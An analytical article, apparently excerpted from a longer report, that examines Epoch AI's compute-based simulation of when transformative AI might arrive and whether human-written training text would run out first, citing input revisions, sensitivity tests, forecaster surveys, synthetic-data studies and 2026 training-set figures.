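| Comparison with tournament forecasts, inputs of August to October 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Convergence Analysis, May 2024 | 2033 | not given | 79% |
| Epoch's page as it now stands | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

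The current page also gives a 57% chance by 2030, and its central 80% of dates runs from 2025 to 2084.

Revisions listed in the page's changelog explain some of the movement. On 31 July 2023, Epoch added the allowance for the upper bound and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the estimate from computer vision. On 20 October, it raised the range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246% because it had decided that all significant training runs were a better guide to the trend than the very largest ones. It also slightly raised the range for algorithms. In the run above, restoring the old spending growth delays TAI from 2031 to 2033, so the spending revision probably accounts for part of the shift from 2036 to 2029.

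The new spending range of "146% to 246%" gives annual growth rates, so each year's spending is 2.46 to 3.46 times the previous year's, or roughly triple, rather than 1.46 to 2.46 times. The higher multiples match Cottier's 90% interval for all systems when it is narrowed to an 80% interval.

Nothing in the changelog explains the median's move from 2033 to 2029. Until January 2024, Epoch plotted its results on the assumption that TAI arrives this century, but dropping that assumption cannot make the median earlier. The research group Convergence Analysis may have used an older copy. Its post appeared two months after Epoch switched off the page's interactive features, and the post's 79% chance of TAI by 2100 is close to the 2023 result.

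Rebuilding the simulation from the page's appendix will not reproduce the 2029 median, because the appendix still lists the original inputs from May 2023. Those inputs are spending growth of about 34–91% and algorithmic progress of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year.

### How far the inputs move the date

Several tests show that the result depends strongly on inputs nobody has measured well. The tests used different versions of the simulation, so each new median should be compared with the default median from the same version.

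| Change | Default median | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' inputs for spending and algorithms | 2036 | 2065 |
| Experts' inputs for spending and algorithms | 2036 | 2052 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Text threshold ten times longer | 2033 | 2057 |
| Refitted scaling law, in a separate notebook | 2054 | 2044 |

The first two tests used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts. Hadshar found that spending growth changed the date most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest run would grow by only 6% to 11% a year. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.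 The 2065 result shows how much the simulation depends on spending, but its inputs had already begun to prove wrong before Hadshar ran the test.

The forecasters themselves expected TAI much later than these results suggest. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that TAI, defined as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, would arrive by 2070. The simulation gave 53% with superforecasters' inputs. The median expert gave 16%, and the simulation gave 65% with experts' inputs. Most of the gap must come from something other than the trends in spending and algorithms, such as the compute requirement or the step from a trained model to an economic transformation.

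Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested the two inputs behind the compute requirement: the slowdown factor (how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one) and k-performance (the length of text over which a transformative model must pass as a human expert). A slowdown factor of 2 to 5 means that human judges are almost ideal, so a model must imitate people far more closely to deceive them. Making the text ten times longer has a similar effect, multiplying the compute requirement by about three million under Hoffmann's scaling law, or by about 40,000 after the 5/7 adjustment. Raising the slowdown factor or shortening the text moved the median date little, and never earlier than 2025, because the simulation had already discounted requirements that past training runs should have met.

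The last test, in April 2024, was of the scaling law itself. Epoch researchers reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published graph and found that the fitted law did not match it. The law implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used about 20. The team also reported a precision that would have required about 600,000 data points, but it probably had about 400. Under the refitted law, loss falls faster as compute grows, so a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes about 400,000 times as much compute instead of three million times.

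Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a notebook that Epoch had published with its research. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the chance of TAI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The notebook treats the requirement differently from the interactive page, so its default median is 2054, while the page's is 2033. Both Epoch models use the original scaling law, and the 21-year gap between them is twice as large as the effect of correcting that law.

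### What Epoch's staff expected

Epoch warned that the simulation's output did not represent its authors' overall views. Barnett published his own forecast in May 2023, in Epoch's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His median was 2045, although his single most likely year was 2029. He gave an 18% chance of TAI before 2030 and 47% before 2043. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing caused a major delay, but he expected substantial regulation and allowed for errors in the model.

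The forecasts differ partly because they define the arrival of TAI differently. The simulation stops when a developer can afford a sufficient training run. Barnett was mainly forecasting the consequences of TAI, such as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, which also requires enough hardware to run many AI workers. He estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could perform at most 10^22 FLOP per second. If each human-equivalent worker needs 10^15 FLOP per second, that hardware could run about 10 million of them, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion. He therefore put the chance of TAI within four years at about 1%.

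Erdil's forecast was later still. In a November 2023 discussion with Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Erdil gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo (Habryka, in *AI Timelines*). Erdil gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model would turn out to have captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait. Changing the simulation's inputs would not have answered his objection, because he objected to relying on this kind of model alone.

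### The inputs and AI in 2026

Later measurements can be used to check the simulation's inputs, but not its compute requirement. The table gives yearly multiples, using the October 2023 inputs from the run above.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Simulation, October 2023 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Physical training compute | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 to 6 |
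| Effective compute | 2.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 |

The spending estimate comes from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). It covers the largest models, so it supports Epoch's October 2023 decision to abandon the slower trend. For physical compute, Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5. For algorithms, the report gives a range of 2 to 6 and Astral Codex Ten uses 3, which produces the total of 10.7. The simulation's mid-range growth in effective compute was therefore close to the growth that followed, and if anything too slow.

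The simulation's starting point was probably too low as well. It used a cost of $61 million for training GPT-4, but a reader of Epoch AI's data dashboard pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had put the cost above $100 million. At eightfold growth a year, this error shifts the date by about three months. The simulation's levels of compute have also been plausible. The run above has about 5×10^26 FLOP of physical compute in 2025, and in February of that year xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

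The simulation also did not let AI speed up AI research, a feedback that would bring TAI closer. Tom Davidson's 2023 model included this effect. According to Epoch AI, the model's default settings gave full automation around 2040, or 2053 without the gains from partial automation. Astral Codex Ten reported that the model gives 2030 with Epoch's more recent inputs. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Epoch's later model, GATE, also included the effect. Both Davidson's model and GATE kept Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement.

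A tenth of the simulated runs reached TAI by 2025, but it has not arrived as of December 2026. Current AI is harder to place on the simulation's scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI on 17 November 2026, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

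The test covers one organisation's tasks, so it provides little evidence about work in general. It also does not show how much additional effective compute TAI would require. The simulation treats TAI as a single threshold and forecasts no milestones below it, so a forecaster cannot use it to convert a shortfall on office tasks into a number of years.

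## Whether training data would run out first

Epoch's simulation sets no limit on training data, so a developer who can afford enough compute always has enough text to use it on. Epoch's own researchers had already found reasons to doubt this assumption. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022) projected how much text and how many images the largest training runs would use, estimated how much people had produced, and worked out when training runs would need more than that.

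### Demand against supply

They projected demand in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which language datasets had doubled every 15.8 months. The largest dataset held about 2×10^12 words. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the paper, warned that this trend could mislead because it depended on an abnormally large increase in compute over the previous decade.

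The second projection therefore started from estimates of future compute. Under compute-optimal training, the best dataset size grows as the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires ten times more data.

For the supply of text, the basic model multiplies the world's population by the share of people online and by the number of words each user writes in a year, then adds up the years. The researchers guessed that a user writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. (Five ten-word messages a day come to almost 20,000.) Four other models reach the total by different routes:

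- People speak or write 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record between 0.5% and 50% of them.
- YouTube, Twitter and blogs hold perhaps 5% to 40% of all text online, which implies 9 to 110 trillion new words a year.
- Search engines index tens of billions of websites. At 500 to 50,000 words each, these hold 10^13 to 10^15 words.
- Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gains 8 to 44 trillion words a year.

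Combining the five models gives a median data stock of 7.4×10^14 words, with a 90% interval from 7×10^13 to 7×10^16. The estimate is useful despite this thousandfold range because demand was growing so fast that a stock ten times larger would last only about four and a half years longer.

Most of this text is low quality. Developers preferred books, scientific papers, code and carefully selected web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of these sources separately.

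| Source | Calculation | Trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 to 30 million e-books of 100,000 words, averaged with an estimate from yearly publishing | 0.62 to 1.8 |
| Papers | Up to 170 million papers of 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 |
| Code | 21 to 65 terabytes on GitHub, about a quarter of it actual source code | 0.32 to 4.2 |

The midpoints add up to about 4.3 trillion words. These three sources made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality data in existing training sets, so dividing by 40% gives about 11 trillion for the whole category. The researchers used the full ranges and got a median of 9 trillion.

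The table shows when demand would overtake each stock, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | Historical trend | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

The compute projection gives a later date for low-quality text because datasets grow more slowly in it. It gives a slightly earlier date for high-quality text, probably because compute-optimal training already required more text than most developers were using. The researchers had spent less time on images and regarded their estimates of image stocks as lower bounds.

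Villalobos and colleagues did not expect training to stop on these dates. In the summary, they called their assumptions "unrealistic" because they had projected current trends with no major gains in data efficiency. They expected easy improvements once people tried hard to use less text, which few had done because text had never been scarce. Developers might also train on synthetic data (text that a model generates), combine text with images and other media, or learn to filter good text out of the low-quality stock. In a poll, Epoch staff gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

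### The 2024 revision

Better filtering soon overturned the estimate for high-quality text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the analysis for public text written by people and moved the median date for running out from 2024 to 2028.

The new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers ran a simulation using ranges instead of single values, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without significantly hurting performance. They also judged that training on the same text several times was equivalent to having three to five times as much data. A fifth of 510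 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, the effective stock that Epoch published.

Epoch AI attributed the change from 2022 to two findings. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which made the high-quality stock five times larger. The second was that training on the same text a few times did little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these findings account for most of the increase from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion.

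Demand for data had grown too, and the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch combined this trend with a new compute projection and gave an 80% chance that developers would first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In the median case, they would do so in 2028, with a compute-optimal training run of 5×10^28 FLOP.

Many developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B about tenfold. With fivefold overtraining the stock of text would last until 2027, and with hundredfold overtraining only until 2025. Developers can also do the reverse and keep enlarging the model on a fixed amount of text. Epoch AI estimated that this could bring gains worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off.

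Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private text from messaging apps and closed platforms could raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using this text would also violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold separate parts of it.

### Training sets and scarcity since 2024

Demand for training text reached the 2022 estimate of supply on schedule. That estimate was nine trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024. The predicted shortage did not occur, because filtered web pages had increased the supply.

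Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in April 2025. Published training set sizes have since stopped growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "more than 32T tokens" for a leading open-weight model. At the growth rate in the 2024 revision, the largest sets would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by late 2026.

The leading closed developers do not publish their figures and may use far more. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, relayed a New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all of that went into pretraining, the compute-optimal amount of text would be about 58 trillion tokens. Tenfold overtraining would take about 180 trillion, and hundredfold about 580 trillion, nearly twice the effective stock. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the overtraining of frontier models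 at "up to 100x". The stock could therefore be largely unused or already exhausted, depending on how many tokens OpenAI trained on, which it has not disclosed.

Some kinds of text are scarce, which Epoch's totals for the whole web do not show. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, described a growing market for data made with experts in fields such as medicine, where public web text is scarce. The value of one supplier, Snorkel AI, tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

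Developers now fill part of the gap with synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the model's training data generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

Rephrasing helps a model absorb more of what a text contains. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. They compared repeating that text with adding versions that a second model had rephrased or turned into questions and answers. They rewarded the second model for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the first model had not yet learned. Adding the rewritten text helped as much as 3.4 to 5.2 times the amount of new human text that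 would have matched repetition.

Synthetic data cannot supply facts that its source lacks. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy, using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. However, one of them declined to answer questions about 67% of the subjects outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text.

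A model can go beyond the text it was trained on where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as in mathematics and programming. The model generates many attempts, a program checks them, and developers keep the correct ones as training text or use the results for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to generate trillions of tokens. Epoch concluded that data would not run out by 2030, although human-written text might.

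Training on synthetic data requires less human text but more compute. In 2024, Epoch AI considered using one model to write the training text for another with ten times its training compute. The first model would have about a third as many parameters. To match the quality of human text, it would have to reason step by step, which would take ten times the compute of running it normally. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, while training takes about 6, so writing the text would take about as much compute as training on it (2 × 1/3 × 10 is roughly 6), doubling the total. That increase is small compared with the orders of magnitude in the Direct Approach, but Epoch called the estimate speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown the technique working at scale in frontier pretraining.

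### How much text the Direct Approach needs

Epoch did not publish the comparison in this subsection. It applies the 20 tokens per parameter of compute-optimal training to a requirement of 10^32 FLOP, the figure used in the simulated run above. Since training takes 6ND FLOP and D is 20N:

D = √(C / 0.3) = √(10^32 / 0.3) ≈ 2×10^16 tokens

This is about 60 times the effective stock in 2024. Hoffmann's fitted constants give an even higher figure, about 10^17 tokens, because they weight data more heavily than parameters at this scale.

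A larger model could not make up for the missing text. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in Hoffmann's law stays at 0.036 nats however many parameters the model has. At the median slowdown factor of 53, a human judge would identify the model's text as machine-written within about 2,600 tokens, less than half the length of a research paper. The constants refitted in 2024 raise this limit to about 8,800 tokens, which is enough for a paper but well below the 21,000 tokens in the middle of the staff's estimates for TAI.

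The simulated run reaches 5×10^28 physical FLOP in 2028, the point at which compute-optimal training uses up the stock of human-written text. TAI arrives three years later, so under the simulation's assumptions about compute, the text would run out first.

Better algorithms might close the gap, but the amount of text needed depends on where the algorithmic gains come from, and the simulation counts them all as extra FLOP. In the simulated run, these gains reach 110-fold by 2031, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP takes only about 9×10^29 physical FLOP.

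| Source of the 110-fold gain | Tokens needed | Multiple of the 2024 stock |
|---|---|---|
| Less computation for each parameter and token | 2×10^16 | 60 |
| A smaller model and less data, in equal measure | 1.7×10^15 | 6 |
| Less data only | 1.7×10^14 | 0.6 |

Faster software for the same calculations saves compute but does not change how much text a model needs. The same is true of "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Only methods that let a model learn more from each token reduce the need for text, and Villalobos and colleagues did not know what share of past progress came from such methods.

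Patel and Han trained small models with the designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and found that better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The gain from better data doesn't settle whether training data would run out, because it came from larger web scrapes and stricter filtering. Neither adds to what people have written, and the 2024 estimate of the stock already accounts for both. Patel and Han also suspected that filtering matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text.

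Rephrasing increases what a model learns from a fixed stock of text. If Yu and Xiong's gains carried over to the largest models, the 60-fold gap would shrink to between 12-fold and 18-fold. But their models had 5% to 15% of the text they needed, while a run of 10^32 FLOP would have less than 2%.

Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio could enlarge the supply to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. The upper end just meets the requirement of 2×10^16 tokens. To illustrate how the supply could get that large, Epoch assumed high estimates for both text and video, a doubling of the total by 2030 and ten passes over the data. Even then, video would have to improve a model's predictions of text as much as text does, and Epoch found little research on whether it would.

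Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in another way, because it produces gains that the Direct Approach barely measures. A developer could run out of human text, fall far short of the k-performance that Barnett and Besiroglu's method requires, and still build TAI. The evidence for this route is strongest in mathematics and programming, and weaker in fields where no program can check the answer.
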